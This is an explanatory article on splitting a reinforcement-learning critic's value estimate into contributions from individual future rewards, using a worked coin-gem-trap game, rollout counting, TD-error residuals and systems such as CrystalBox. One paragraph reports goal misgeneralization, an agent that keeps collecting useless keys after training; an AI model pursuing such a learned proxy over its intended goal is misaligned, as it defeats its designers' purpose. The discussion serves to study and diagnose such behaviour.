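# Decomposing a state's estimated value into contributions of future rewards

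## What a critic's value is and why its sources cannot be read off

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act from numerical rewards. Many of these programs contain a critic, a learned function that takes in the agent's present situation and outputs one number, an estimate of the reward still to come. For some position in a video game, the critic might output 2.10. That number combines the effects of coins the player will probably collect, hazards it may run into and perhaps a prize at the end, without showing how much each contributes. Decomposing a value means splitting it back into those contributions. Researchers have several methods for this, some of which account for the rewards that actually follow from a situation, while others try to account for the critic's estimate, which can be wrong.

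### States, policies and rewards

A state is the information describing the agent's situation at one moment, such as the position of every object on a game screen. A policy is the rule for choosing an action in each state. It either picks one action outright or gives each possible action a probability (Saulières, 2026, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*). After every action, the environment moves to a new state, often partly by chance, and returns a reward, which may be positive, negative or zero.

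Designers usually write the reward as a sum of terms. One example is Lunar Lander, a standard test in which the agent must land a spacecraft on a pad. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) lists a reward for landing, penalties for crashing and for engine use, and smaller terms for things like staying upright and touching down on both legs. Each labelled term is a reward source, and a reward event is one occasion on which a source contributes to the reward.

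The return from a state is the sum of all rewards from that moment on, with later rewards counting for less. A reward at a delay of k steps is multiplied by γᵏ, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. In an example from the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 at a delay of 15 steps and 0.84 at 17 steps. Discounting keeps the sum finite for an agent that might run forever. More intuitively, a discount of 0.9 amounts to assuming a 10% chance at every step that the interaction stops.

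Since chance enters both the actions and the environment, one state can lead to many different returns. Its true value is the expected return, the average over all the ways things could go:

V(s) = E[ r(0) + γ r(1) + γ² r(2) + … ]

Here r(k) is the reward at delay k. A state's true value is defined for a particular policy and environment, so changing either can change the value even if the state looks the same.

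A state's value can differ greatly from its reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) constructs a three-state environment in which the only way to a large payoff runs through a state that gives a reward of −1 on every visit. That middle state still has a high value because it leads to the payoff.

A state's true value depends on the policy and the environment. The critic is a function, now usually a neural network, trained to approximate that value.

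### A coin, a gem and a trap

A small invented game with a discount of 0.9 illustrates the arithmetic. All delays count from the start state. The agent always picks up a coin worth +1 at delay 2 and then reaches a fork, where the policy always takes the risky route. On that route, the agent finds a gem worth +4 at delay 5 with probability 0.5, falls into a trap worth −2 at delay 3 with probability 0.25, and otherwise gets nothing. The safe route has a second coin, worth +1, at delay 4.

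| Reward source | Reward | Delay | Probability | Discount | Component value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | +1 | 2 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Gem | +4 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.59 | 1.18 |
| Trap | −2 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.73 | −0.36 |
| Total | | | | | 1.63 |

Each component value is the product of the reward, its probability and its discount. The components sum to 1.63, the true value of the start state. The second coin contributes nothing because the agent never reaches it under this policy. Under a policy that took the safe route, the value would be 1.47, all of it from coins.

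The figure of 1.63 is an average over runs of the game, and no single run returns it. A run that finds the gem returns 3.17, a run that hits the trap returns −0.65, and a run that meets neither returns 0.81. The trained critic, however, outputs 2.10 for the start state.

### How bootstrapping leaves a single number

The most direct way to train a critic is to wait for an episode to end, work out the return from each state along the way, and move the critic's estimate for that state towards it. This is Monte Carlo estimation. It is noisy, since the return of one episode depends on a great deal of luck, and most work in the field has preferred bootstrapping, which trains the critic towards the next reward plus its own discounted estimate for the next state. The difference between that target and the present estimate is the temporal-difference error, or TD error:

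δ = r + γ V(next state) − V(present state)

Each update shifts the current estimate by a fraction of δ. The agent can learn about the beginning of an episode before reaching the end.

*Reinforcement Learning* works through a corridor of three states with an exit past the last one. Reaching the exit pays 1 and nothing else pays anything. The discount is 0.9, all estimates start at zero, and each update moves an estimate the whole way to its target. In the first episode the agent wanders about and eventually steps out, and only the estimate for stepping out of the last state changes, from 0 to 1. In the second episode the agent steps from the middle state to the last one. It receives no reward for this, but the estimate at the far end of the step is now 1, so the estimate for the middle state becomes 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. In the third episode the same thing happens one state further back, and the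 first state gets 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. (The algorithm in the example is Q-learning, which keeps an estimate for every action in every state, but the arithmetic is the same for a critic that values states.)

The corridor has only one reward, so it is easy to guess where the 0.81 came from. The sources are harder to see in the coin game. Suppose training has gone perfectly and every estimate equals the true value. At the fork, the trap contributes 0.25 × (−2) and the gem, two steps further on, contributes 0.5 × 0.81 × 4, for a total of 1.12. One step before the fork the agent collects the coin, so the value there is 1 + 0.9 × 1.12 = 2.01. The two states before that give no reward, and their values are 0.9 × 2.01 = 1.81 and 0.9 × 1.81 = 1.63.

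The update for the start state used only a reward of zero and the number 1.81, so it had no separate terms for the coin, gem, trap or probabilities. The addition at the fork had already combined the gem and the trap into one number, and the addition at the state before the fork had combined that number with the coin.

Bootstrapping also merges experience from different episodes. *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning* (Greydanus and Olah, 2019) shows that Monte Carlo estimation averages over the runs that happened, while bootstrapping averages over every path that could be spliced together from those runs at the states where they cross. An estimate may therefore rest partly on a route the agent never followed from end to end. A neural network also merges experience across similar states, because adjusting the network for one state shifts its output for others. The paper gives the example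 of a grid divided by a long barrier. An estimator that uses straight-line distance treats squares on opposite sides of the barrier as neighbours, and bootstrapping amplifies the resulting errors far more than Monte Carlo estimation does. Some of a critic's 2.10 could therefore come from rewards that never follow from the start state.

### Why the true value is a sum of components

Although training discards the labels, the true value itself splits without remainder, and the proof takes a few lines. Let rᵢ(k) be the reward from source i at delay k. The reward at each delay is the sum over sources, so:

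V(s) = E[ Σₖ γᵏ r(k) ]
 = E[ Σₖ γᵏ Σᵢ rᵢ(k) ]
 = Σᵢ Σₖ γᵏ E[ rᵢ(k) ]

The last step follows from the linearity of expectation, which means that the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages. (This also holds for infinitely many steps if rewards are bounded and the discount is below 1.) Each term γᵏ E[rᵢ(k)] is the component value of one source at one delay. Adding one source's terms over all delays gives that source's component value, which is how the table's value of 1.18 for the gem is calculated. Adding the terms for one delay over all sources gives the component value of that time step.

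MacGlashan and colleagues state the result for a value split by reward source, with an adjustable weight on each source. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) proves it for a value split by time step. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) combines the two splits to show, for example, how much of a value comes from coins three steps ahead.

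The proof does not require the rewards to be independent. The gem and the trap never occur in the same run, but their component values still add up. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that each source can also be an arbitrarily nonlinear function of the state, as long as the sources are added together. The proof would not cover a game that multiplied the coins by a speed bonus until someone decided how to split the product between coins and speed.

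However, every expectation in the sum must refer to the same policy. The figures 0.81, 1.18 and −0.36 describe an agent that takes the risky route. They don't show what an agent would do, or what its value would be, if it had learned in a game without gems.

### Why the sum does not give back its parts

A state's value is the sum of its components, but the components cannot be recovered from the value without further information. If we know only that the coin, gem and trap components sum to 1.63, we have one equation with three unknowns, and infinitely many combinations satisfy it. A guaranteed reward of 2.01 at delay 2 with nothing afterwards would produce the same value as the whole gamble. Knowing the size of each reward is not enough either, because a higher probability can offset a longer delay. A gem at delay 5 with probability 0.5 has the same component value as a gem at delay 4 with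 probability 0.45.

In an example from Towers and colleagues, a drone chooses between flying up to a treasure chest worth 4 points and flying down along a row of coins worth 1 point each, with a discount factor of 0.95. Going up has a value of 3.26, and going down has a value of 3.52. These two numbers don't show that the first value comes from a single distant reward and the second from four small ones, which contribute 0.95, 0.90, 0.86 and 0.81.

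Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, prove this point as a theorem, using an undiscounted two-move game. The first move leads to an upper or a lower position and gives no reward. From either position, one action gives a reward of 2 and the other gives 1. Both first moves are therefore worth 2 to an agent that plays optimally, so the starting position has a value of 2 whichever move the agent intends to make. Yau and colleagues conclude that no method applied after training can recover which future a value reflects, and that this information has to be collected while the agent learns. MacGlashan and colleagues do something similar by giving the critic a separate output for each reward source.

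The counterexample fully supports the claim about the number alone, but it gives weaker support to a claim about all explanation after training. Someone who also has the policy and a copy of the environment can run the agent from the starting position and watch which way it goes. Yau and colleagues separately object that such a run shows what the agent does now, while the learned value reflects what happened during training. The two can disagree if, for instance, the environment has changed since training or the learning method has a systematic bias.

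### Two questions about one number

That objection rests on a distinction between two questions. The first is what rewards follow from a state, which concerns the environment and the policy. The second is what the critic's number represents, which concerns a trained function. If the critic is exactly right, the component values are at least a consistent answer to both.

In the coin game, the critic's estimate is wrong. All the rewards that follow from the start state contribute 0.81, 1.18 and −0.36, which add up to 1.63, but the critic outputs 2.10. The breakdown also doesn't establish that even 1.63 of that output came from those rewards in those proportions. The critic would output 2.10 if training had produced accurate estimates of the coin and the trap but inflated the gem to 1.65. It would also output 2.10 if training had left out the trap altogether and added 0.11 of error. Such discrepancies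 are common in practice. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) reports critics that give overly similar values to different states, and *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) reports a critic that ranks next states barely better than chance when its values for them are close together.

Yau and colleagues show that the two questions can have different answers in blackjack. They trained one agent well and another on a small, fixed store of past games, and for each they kept a running record of the future states that had gone into its values. The poorly trained agent's record put too much weight on going bust after taking another card. This excess weight, rather than the actual odds of the game, explains why the agent tends to stop early.

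Baird's counterexample, as presented in *Reinforcement Learning*, has seven states and every reward is zero, so the true value of each state is also zero. Yet if the critic bootstraps on data from a policy other than the one it is meant to evaluate, its parameters grow without limit. Future rewards cannot account for the resulting value estimates, because all the rewards are zero.

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, make much the same distinction between explaining outcomes and explaining predictions of outcomes, which they say earlier work often blurs. Their method gives credit to features of the state instead of to future rewards, but their example applies here too. A self-driving car navigates by road signs that show a direction and a distance, but it uses only the direction. The distance on the sign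 has no influence on how far the car travels, though it is very useful to an observer who wants to predict this. The distance should therefore get no credit in an explanation of the journey, but a good deal in an explanation of the observer's prediction.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that for ordinary predictive models, which kind of faithfulness is better depends on the application. That seems right for critics too. A designer who wants to know whether the agent will earn its points from coins or gems needs to know which rewards follow, and the critic's errors are a distraction, while someone checking the critic needs to know about those errors.

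One reason to check the critic is to learn whether it assigns a state a high value only because of later rewards. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent whose only reward came from opening chests. In mazes with more keys than chests, the agent kept collecting keys it could not use. A high value next to a key may therefore reflect reward from chests opened later, or it may no longer depend on that reward.

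## Counting the rewards that arrive by running the policy from the state

The most direct way to learn which rewards follow from a state is to start the agent there, run the policy, and record each reward with its label. Averaging over many rollouts gives an estimate of each component's value. The method requires the policy, a reward function with labelled terms, and an environment that can start from the chosen state, but not the critic.

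Before the first rollout, someone has to decide what to count, which policy to run and where to run it.

### What to count

Reward sources are the usual unit, since designers can act on the result by changing a term's weight. Time steps are more useful when the rewards are all alike, as with the drone's row of coins, and the question is how soon they arrive. A single reward event is a good unit only if it can be matched from run to run, as "the coin by the door" can. "The third coin collected" may be a different coin each time.

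Grouping events shortens the account but can hide losses. If we count everything on the coin game's risky route as one group, the entry is +0.82, which includes the trap's −0.36 but doesn't show it. It is safest to log each reward event separately, with its label, delay and undiscounted amount, and to group the entries afterwards. Regrouping a log takes almost no work, but a missing label may mean running everything again.

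### Which policy and which environment

A trained agent often has more than one policy. During training it may act partly at random in order to explore, and its operators may switch the randomness off afterwards. To forecast what the deployed agent will earn, run the policy as deployed. For a comparison with the critic, the right policy is the one the critic learned to evaluate, which often includes the exploration. (Q-learning is an exception. Its estimates refer to a policy that always takes the best-looking action, even while the agent explores.)

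Exploration changes each reward's contribution as well as the total value. If the agent in the coin game took the safe route in 10% of runs, the gem's contribution would fall from 1.18 to 1.06, the trap's would shrink in magnitude to −0.33, and the second coin's would rise from 0 to 0.07.

If the policy changed quickly towards the end of training, the critic's value estimate may still reflect how the agent used to behave, so it sometimes makes sense to run an earlier version of the policy.

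Rollouts in the training environment show which rewards the critic could have learned from, and rollouts in the deployment environment show which rewards the agent will get now. For the key-collecting agent, rollouts in the training mazes would show keys followed by chests, and rollouts in mazes with surplus keys would show many keys followed by no reward.

### Reward terms that need care

A single action can earn more than one reward term. *ProAct* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains language-model agents on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The agent gets +1 for each box it pushes onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, and +10 for completing the level, so the push that places the last box earns 11. Grouping rewards by source assigns 1 point to "boxes" and 10 to "completion", while grouping them by event assigns all 11 to the last push. Either grouping works as long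 as each point is counted once. The labelled terms must add up to the reward the agent received at every step, which provides a simple check for double counting.

When the only reward comes at the end of an episode, there is little to split. If success gives a reward of 1 and nothing else is rewarded, the value is the probability of success, discounted for the delay. Rollouts can estimate that probability and show when success occurs. Grouping the successful rollouts by route can also split the value, for example into wins through the left door and wins through the right. Return decomposition is a different task, which divides the reward among the steps that led to it.

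Shaping rewards are extra terms that guide learning, for example by paying the agent for getting closer to a goal. A common form gives each state s a potential Φ(s) and pays γΦ(next state) − Φ(present state) at every step. In the discounted sum over a run of T steps, everything cancels except the two ends:

Σₖ γᵏ [γ Φ(s(k+1)) − Φ(s(k))] = γᵀ Φ(s(T)) − Φ(s(0))

If the potential is zero at the end of the episode, shaping contributes exactly −Φ(s(0)), whatever the agent does. With a potential of 0.3 at the start of the coin game, the shaping component would be −0.3 on both the risky and safe routes. A split by time step would instead show a series of gains and losses, which a reader could easily mistake for real changes in the agent's prospects. It is better to log shaping as a separate source. The count has to include it if the critic learned from it, but it can be left out when judging how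 well the agent does its task.

Some algorithms also give the agent a bonus for keeping its choices random. In soft actor-critic, a widely used method, the critic's estimate includes this entropy bonus, although the environment's reward function does not, so the bonus should be logged as another reward source. A critic that values actions leaves out the bonus for the current action and starts with the next one. The bonus can be large. A policy that always chooses evenly between two actions has an entropy of 0.69 per step. With a weight of 0.1 and a discount of 0.9, its bonuses over an endless future add up to 0.69, nearly as much as the coin's 0.81. Proximal policy optimization, another common method, usually adds the bonus to the policy's training objective and not to the reward, in which case it should be left out of the count.

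### Letting a language model split the reward code

A reward function is often a single block of code that returns one number. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to split that number into its terms. The system answers plain-English questions about a trained agent, which in this case controls two pumps to keep the water in two tanks at target levels. The model, GPT-4.1 by default, receives the reward function's Python code and a description of the plant, and writes a new function that outputs each term separately, with a short name for each. If the new code crashes, another instance of the model suggests a fix and the first one tries again. The system then simulates the plant under the policy and plots each term over time. In one example, the error in the second tank accounts for most of the penalty at first and then shrinks fastest.

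This reward is easy to split, because it is already a sum:

r = −[100 (error in tank 1)² + 100 (error in tank 2)² + (change in pump settings)²]

Even here, the code does not determine what counts as one term, because the last term adds the changes of two pumps and could just as well be split into two.

Kim and colleagues do not measure how often the split is right. Their accuracy figures, such as 97.5% for the best setting, are for matching a user's question to the right tool. They describe an evaluator model that checks both reward code and policy code, but its published prompt covers only policies. Comparing the totals from the old and new functions on the same steps would be a sensible safeguard, since it would catch a missing or duplicated term, though not a misnamed one. Their agent learned with soft actor-critic, but their formula for the decomposed value has no entropy term, so the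 plots show the rewards from the tanks and not the full value that such a critic estimates.

### Running the rollouts and averaging them

The rest of the procedure is mechanical:

1. Restore the environment to the chosen state, along with any memory the agent carries.
2. Give the random number generator a fresh seed.
3. Run the policy until the episode ends or reaches a fixed horizon, and log each reward with its source and delay.
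4. Discount each reward for its delay, counting from the chosen state, and add up the results for each source.
5. Repeat this n times. For each source, the average of the n sums estimates the component value, and their standard deviation divided by √n is the standard error.

Each rollout needs a fresh random seed, which is easy to forget. A full snapshot can include the state of the random number generator, and if every rollout restores that same state, all of them will be identical. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) points out that the usual error formula assumes independent rollouts and fails when they share their randomness.

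In the coin game, the gem's entry is 4 × 0.59 = 2.36 in half the rollouts and 0 in the other half, so its standard deviation is 1.18. With 100 rollouts, the standard error is 1.18/10, or 0.12. Reducing it to 0.02 takes (1.18/0.02)², or about 3,500 rollouts.

| Reward source | Component value | Standard deviation of one rollout | Standard error with 100 rollouts | Rollouts for a standard error of 0.02 |
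|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | 0.81 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Gem | 1.18 | 1.18 | 0.12 | about 3,500 |
| Trap | −0.36 | 0.63 | 0.06 | about 1,000 |
| Total | 1.63 | 1.63 | 0.16 | about 6,600 |

(The gem's mean and standard deviation match because its probability is one half. For the total, the match is a coincidence.)

If 54 runs out of 100 found the gem and 22 hit the trap, the estimated contributions would be 1.28 for the gem and −0.32 for the trap, both within one standard error of the true values. Estimating the total to the same precision takes more rollouts than estimating any of its parts. A run that finds the gem also escapes the trap, so the two contributions tend to rise and fall together. The total's standard error should therefore be calculated from the totals of the individual runs. Treating the parts' errors as independent would give 0.13 instead of 0.16. Using the right standard error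 matters most for the residual, which is the critic's estimate minus the counted total, because the residual takes on all the noise in the count.

### Rare rewards and distant rewards

For a reward of 1 that arrives with probability p, the variance of the average over n rollouts is p(1 − p)/n, as *The Critical Horizon* states for success or failure at the end of an episode. It is largest when p is one half and zero when the outcome is certain. The error grows relative to the component as p falls, even though the variance is small for rare rewards.

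If the coin game also has a jackpot of 1,000 that arrives at delay 5 with probability 0.001, the jackpot's component value is 0.59, half that of the gem. A batch of 100 rollouts has a 90% chance of missing the jackpot. The average and the standard error are then both zero, so the jackpot appears to be worth nothing, with no uncertainty. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the component value would take about 100,000 rollouts. If a source never pays in n rollouts, it is more honest to report an upper bound. With 95% confidence, the probability that it pays in a rollout is below roughly 3/n. After 100 rollouts without a jackpot, this bound allows a component value of up to about 18.

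Starting some rollouts from later states can save effort. *Variance-Optimal State Resampling for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) deals with tasks in which rollouts from the start often all earn the same reward, while rollouts from intermediate states have mixed outcomes. It aims to improve training, but starting from intermediate states also helps with counting rewards. If a prize lies behind a door that opens in one run out of 50, ordinary rollouts can estimate how often and how soon the door opens, and extra rollouts from saved states just past it can estimate what follows. Multiplying the two estimates and discounting for the delay gives the prize's component value. The saved states must be a fair sample of those that runs reach after passing through the door, since picking only promising ones would inflate the result.

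Some episodes are too long to simulate in full, and stopping after T steps drops every later reward. If no reward exceeds R in size, the resulting error is at most γᵀR/(1 − γ). With R equal to 1, keeping this bound below 0.1 takes 44 steps at a discount of 0.9 and 688 at a discount of 0.99.

The value lost by stopping the count early may all come from one source. The first five steps of the coin game, at delays 0 to 4, include the coin and the trap but not the gem. A count that stopped there would give 0.81 for the coin, −0.36 for the trap and 0 for the gem, even though the gem contributes the most to the state's value.

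Adding the critic's estimate at the cut-off would supply the missing value, but as a single number that is not broken down by reward and carries the critic's errors. Another option is to replace the discount with a 10% chance of ending the run after each step, and count all rewards at full value. The averages are then correct without a fixed horizon, but noisier. The gem's standard deviation rises from 1.18 to 1.82, and a standard error of 0.02 takes about 8,300 rollouts, though the runs are shorter.

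### Comparing two accounts under the same luck

Often the question is how an account changes, for example with a different action or a revised policy. The comparison is far more precise if both versions face the same random events, a technique called common random numbers. Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, give the variance of the average difference over n pairs of runs:

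Var = [Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)] / n

A second policy for the coin game might waste one step before the fork, so that the gem arrives at delay 6 instead of 5. This would lower the gem's component by 0.12. With 100 independent rollouts of each policy, the standard error of the difference is 0.16, which is larger than the effect. If the two policies' rollouts are paired to share the same random outcomes, both policies find the gem in the same runs, and the standard error falls to 0.012.

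This works only if the covariance is positive. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) finds that runs with the same seed are often positively correlated in an economic simulation, but that pairing gives no advantage when the correlation is absent. By the formula above, a negative correlation would make pairing worse than using independent runs.

Reusing a seed does not guarantee that each event gets the same random number, either. A seed fixes a sequence of random numbers, which a program uses in order. Buffalo and colleagues give the example of a simulated vaccine that has no effect. The program still uses a random number for each person to check whether the vaccine works, so every later event gets a different number than it did without the vaccine. Their remedy is to compute each random number from the seed and the identity of the event, such as "person 12 meets person 40 on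 day 3". The problem affects only paired comparisons, and each version's average over many independent seeds remains correct.

The benchmark in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) simulates eight firefighting crews and vehicles on a burning grid, and it can replay any moment with one agent's action changed. In a test that measured how much burning one agent prevented in a single step, the variance was 934 times larger with independent random draws than with shared ones. Independent draws also made 46.9% of the measurements negative, although fighting the fire can never increase the burning in this simulator.

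That comparison covers one step, before the two runs have had time to diverge. Replays to the end of the episode were much noisier. Moghaddasi tried to rank the 20 actions available to an agent by the return that followed, but even 256 replays per action, with shared draws, were not enough to reach the precision set in advance. A single action often has little effect on the return compared with everything else that happens in a fire.

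### States that cannot be restored

Simulators can often save and load their state. The documentation for the physics simulator Genesis World, *Checkpoints and simulation state*, describes a fast snapshot for resetting episodes and a copy of the whole scene that continues exactly as the original would. MuJoCo, another physics simulator, can save its state at several levels of detail. ubi-coro's tutorial *Restoring the MuJoCo State* shows how to read the state back after loading and compare it with the original. A stricter test is to let the original run on, load the snapshot, repeat the same actions with the same random numbers and check that both runs agree to the end. In the wildfire simulator, restoring only the fire would not be enough, because the agents' positions, water supplies and timers affect which actions succeed.

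An exact snapshot can also restore information that is hidden from the agent. Suppose the coin game sets at the start of each episode whether the risky route will lead to the gem, the trap or nothing, and the agent can't see which. Every rollout from one saved snapshot would then end the same way, and the gem's component would be either 2.36 or 0. Given what the agent can see, the component should be the average, 1.18.

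Jiang (2025), in *Selecting Belief-State Approximations in Simulators with Latent States*, explains that each rollout should begin with a fresh draw of the hidden variables from their probability distribution given everything the agent has observed so far. One exact method is to simulate many histories and keep those that match the observed one, but the number of simulations needed grows exponentially with the length of the history, so in practice people use approximations.

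The obvious way to run the rollout is to draw the hidden variables once and continue from there. Jiang also considers redrawing them after every step, using the longer history. The two methods give the same result if the draws are exact, but can differ if they are approximate. Someone might choose an approximation because it predicts the agent's next observation well. Such an approximation can still be wrong about a hidden variable that doesn't affect the next observation, and if the rollout draws only once, that error can distort everything afterward. Redrawing at every step limits this distortion but adds a new error each time.

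When no simulator can return to the state, one can average the rewards that followed earlier visits to it in the logs, provided there were enough visits. Another option is to run the policy in a learned model of the environment. *Look Back* (2026) uses such a model to train policies on alternative outcomes without resetting a simulator. Rollouts in a learned model count predicted rewards, so the model's errors affect the counts.

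### CrystalBox: rollouts in advance, predictions on demand

For example, nobody can restore or simulate internet traffic conditions well. A program that streams video has to choose the picture quality of the next few seconds without knowing how fast the connection will be. *CrystalBox* (Patel, Abdu Jyothi and Narodytska, 2024) deals with this by running the rollouts in advance and training a predictor on the results.

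Controllers of this kind learn in a simulator that replays traces, which are records of network conditions over time. Patel and colleagues keep the finished policy fixed, run it on the training traces and log each reward term separately. They then compute each term's discounted return from many of the states visited, and train a neural network by supervised learning to predict these returns from the state and the action. The network has shared layers followed by a separate branch for each reward term. For the state, it uses the policy network's internal representation, which makes early learning less noisy than using the raw state.

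Some rollouts follow the policy throughout. Others begin with an exploratory action and follow the policy afterwards, so that the predictor also learns about actions the policy would not have taken. An operator can then ask why the controller chose medium quality over high quality. In one of the paper's examples, two moments in a video stream have very similar histories, yet the controller picks medium quality in one and high quality in the other. The predicted components show that high quality would lead to stalling in the first case but not in the second.

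In the extended version, *CrystalBox* (2023), each return covers only five steps, on the grounds that a change in video quality shows its effect almost at once. After each sampled state, the procedure skips the next few, since neighbouring states have strongly correlated returns. Rewards that follow an exploratory action never count towards earlier states, so exploration doesn't affect the policy's own figures. The returns are scaled from 0 to 1 because the raw terms differ by orders of magnitude, so adding the components together requires undoing the scaling first.

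Patel and colleagues tested the method on two tasks. For adaptive bitrate streaming, they used maguro, the best controller on the public streaming platform Puffer. The reward combines picture quality with penalties for changes in quality and for stalling. For congestion control, they used Aurora, which sets the rate at which a computer sends data. The reward combines throughput, latency and loss.

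The predictor was compared with two ways of running rollouts on the spot. Both use a training trace to stand in for the connection's unknown future. Naive sampling picks a trace at random, and distribution-aware sampling picks one from a cluster that resembles the recent conditions. On traces held out from training, the predictor had the lowest error for all three reward terms in both tasks, both for the actions the policy took and for alternatives. It took under 10 milliseconds, compared with 50 to 250 for the sampling methods.

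The result is convincing for networks, but it doesn't show that a predictor beats rollouts in general. The sampling methods did badly because they had to guess the future conditions. In a game that can be reset to the exact state, rollouts don't have to guess, and a predictor could at best match their average. The size of the differences also depends on the choice of traces. Most of the streaming traces come from connections fast enough for the highest quality, where the right policy is simple and every method does well. With all traces included, the differences in error shrank, but the methods ranked in the same order.

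Patel and colleagues also used the predicted components to warn of drops in performance, and the methods differed more clearly on these rare events. In video streaming, the sampling methods missed every long stall, while the predictor caught most of them with few false alarms. The sampling methods were better at detecting large drops in quality, but they raised more false alarms.

Patel and colleagues tried training the predictor together with the controller in congestion control, using a weighted sum of the two training objectives, but this failed. Giving the controller more weight made it nearly as good as one trained alone, but the predictions got worse. Giving the predictor more weight made the controller worse without improving the predictions. They hypothesize that the returns are already noisy, and that a constantly changing policy also shifts the prediction target.

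Patel and colleagues state that CrystalBox converges to the policy's true values because it is a form of Monte Carlo estimation applied to each reward term. With the five-step limit, these are the true component values over the next five steps, under the conditions in the traces. A neural network will approach them only with enough data and capacity. The method uses no critic, so an error like the one in the coin game's 2.10 could not affect it. It also does not bootstrap, unlike predictors that learn each component by temporal differences.

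### The cost for language-model agents

Rollouts take little computation when the policy is a small network, but an agent built on a large language model may write hundreds of words of reasoning before every move. Yu and colleagues measured 3 to 6 seconds per step for a model with 4 billion parameters, which is small for a language model. At that speed, running 100 rollouts of 100 steps one after another would take between 8 and 17 hours for a single state. Running them in parallel would take less time but the same amount of computation.

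Yu and colleagues needed value estimates for many states during training, so they replaced the language model in the rollouts with a policy that chooses moves at random. In 2048, a game about merging numbered tiles, the random policy completes over 1,000 rollouts in less than 3 seconds. With 100 or 1,000 random rollouts per estimate, the agent learned to play 2048 better than it did from immediate rewards alone, but estimates from 10 rollouts were too noisy to help.

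Random rollouts can badly misrepresent which rewards the agent itself will collect. In the coin game, a policy that picks a route at random earns 0.81 from the first coin, 0.59 from the gem, −0.18 from the trap and 0.33 from the second coin. The total of 1.55 is close to the agent's 1.63, but the gem's share is half what it is for the agent, and a fifth of the value comes from the second coin, which the agent never picks up.

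The total can also be far off. Random moves rarely solve a Sokoban level, so most rollouts there return nothing, even from a state where a competent agent would finish in a few moves. Yu and colleagues found that 10 rollouts per estimate trained the agent better than 100 or 1,000, and they suggest that averaging over many failures dilutes the few successes. For counting rewards, that average is correct for the random policy, but adding rollouts doesn't bring it closer to what the real agent would collect. A few rollouts with the real agent would be more useful. In the coin game, 25 of them would measure the gem's component with a standard error of 0.24, and none would include the second coin.

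## Comparing the count with the critic's own number

The count is the total reward that follows from a state in rollouts, computed without the critic. The residual is the critic's estimate minus this count, and it measures how far the two differ.

At the start of the coin game, the residual is 2.10 − 1.63 = 0.47, so the critic overestimates the state by 0.47. The subtraction only makes sense if the count uses the same discount factor, policy and reward terms as the critic's training. (Papers on critics also use the term "Bellman residual" for the average TD error at a single state. *Error-Guided Bellman Calibration for Semi-Offline Value Estimation* (2026) keeps the two quantities apart, since the error in a state's value also depends on the Bellman residuals at the states that follow.)

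### The residual as a sum of TD errors

Let V stand for the trained critic and s(k) for the state at delay k. Rearranging the definition of the TD error gives:

V(s(k)) = r(k) + γ V(s(k+1)) − δ(k)

Start with V(s(0)), replace V(s(1)) on the right with its own version of this equation, and continue for T steps:

V(s(0)) = Σₖ γᵏ r(k) + γᵀ V(s(T)) − Σₖ γᵏ δ(k)

The sums run from k = 0 to T − 1. The critic's value equals the discounted rewards received, plus the discounted critic value at the last state, minus the discounted sum of TD errors. This rearranges the definition of the TD errors, so it holds exactly on every run, however inaccurate the critic is. A run of the coin game that finds the gem returns 3.17, so its discounted TD errors add up to 3.17 − 2.10 = 1.07. On a run that hits the trap, they add up to −2.75.

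No reward follows the end of an episode, so the value there is zero and the middle term disappears. Averaging over complete episodes turns the sum of rewards into the true value, which leaves:

residual = −E[ Σₖ γᵏ δ(k) ]

Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, derive the same relation for a critic that values actions. They point out that a neural network never satisfies the bootstrapping equation exactly, so each step leaves a small error, and these errors can add up to a large overestimate.

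On each run, the discounted TD errors add up to the return minus the critic's estimate. Their sum therefore adds no information about the residual's size beyond what the returns give, but the individual errors show where along the run the residual arises.

### Where the overestimate disappears

Suppose the agent can see, one step after the fork, whether it is heading for the gem. Three different critics would all output 2.10 at the start. The first treats the gem as 70% likely instead of 50%. The second has the right probability but values the gem at 5.6 instead of 4. The third ignores the trap and overvalues the coin by 0.11. The table gives their discounted TD errors, averaged over many runs.

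| Step | Gem valued as 70% likely | Gem valued at 5.6 | Trap ignored, coin overvalued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin (delay 2) | 0 | 0 | −0.11 |
| Leaving the fork (delay 3) | −0.47 | 0 | −0.36 |
| Gem (delay 5) | 0 | −0.47 | 0 |
| All steps | −0.47 | −0.47 | −0.47 |

The residual is 0.47 in every case, so it cannot distinguish these critics, but a plot of the average TD errors can. If the critic has the wrong probability, the excess disappears at the fork, where only half the runs turn out to lead to the gem. If it has the wrong reward, the excess lasts until the agent picks up the gem.

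Even the plot does not always identify the source. A critic that leaves out the trap outputs 1.62 at the fork, and so does one that includes the trap but values the gem as if it were 65% likely. If their other estimates also agree, the two critics have identical TD errors on every run. A different state, such as a fork with no trap, would distinguish them, because the first critic's estimate would be correct there and the second's would be 0.50 too high.

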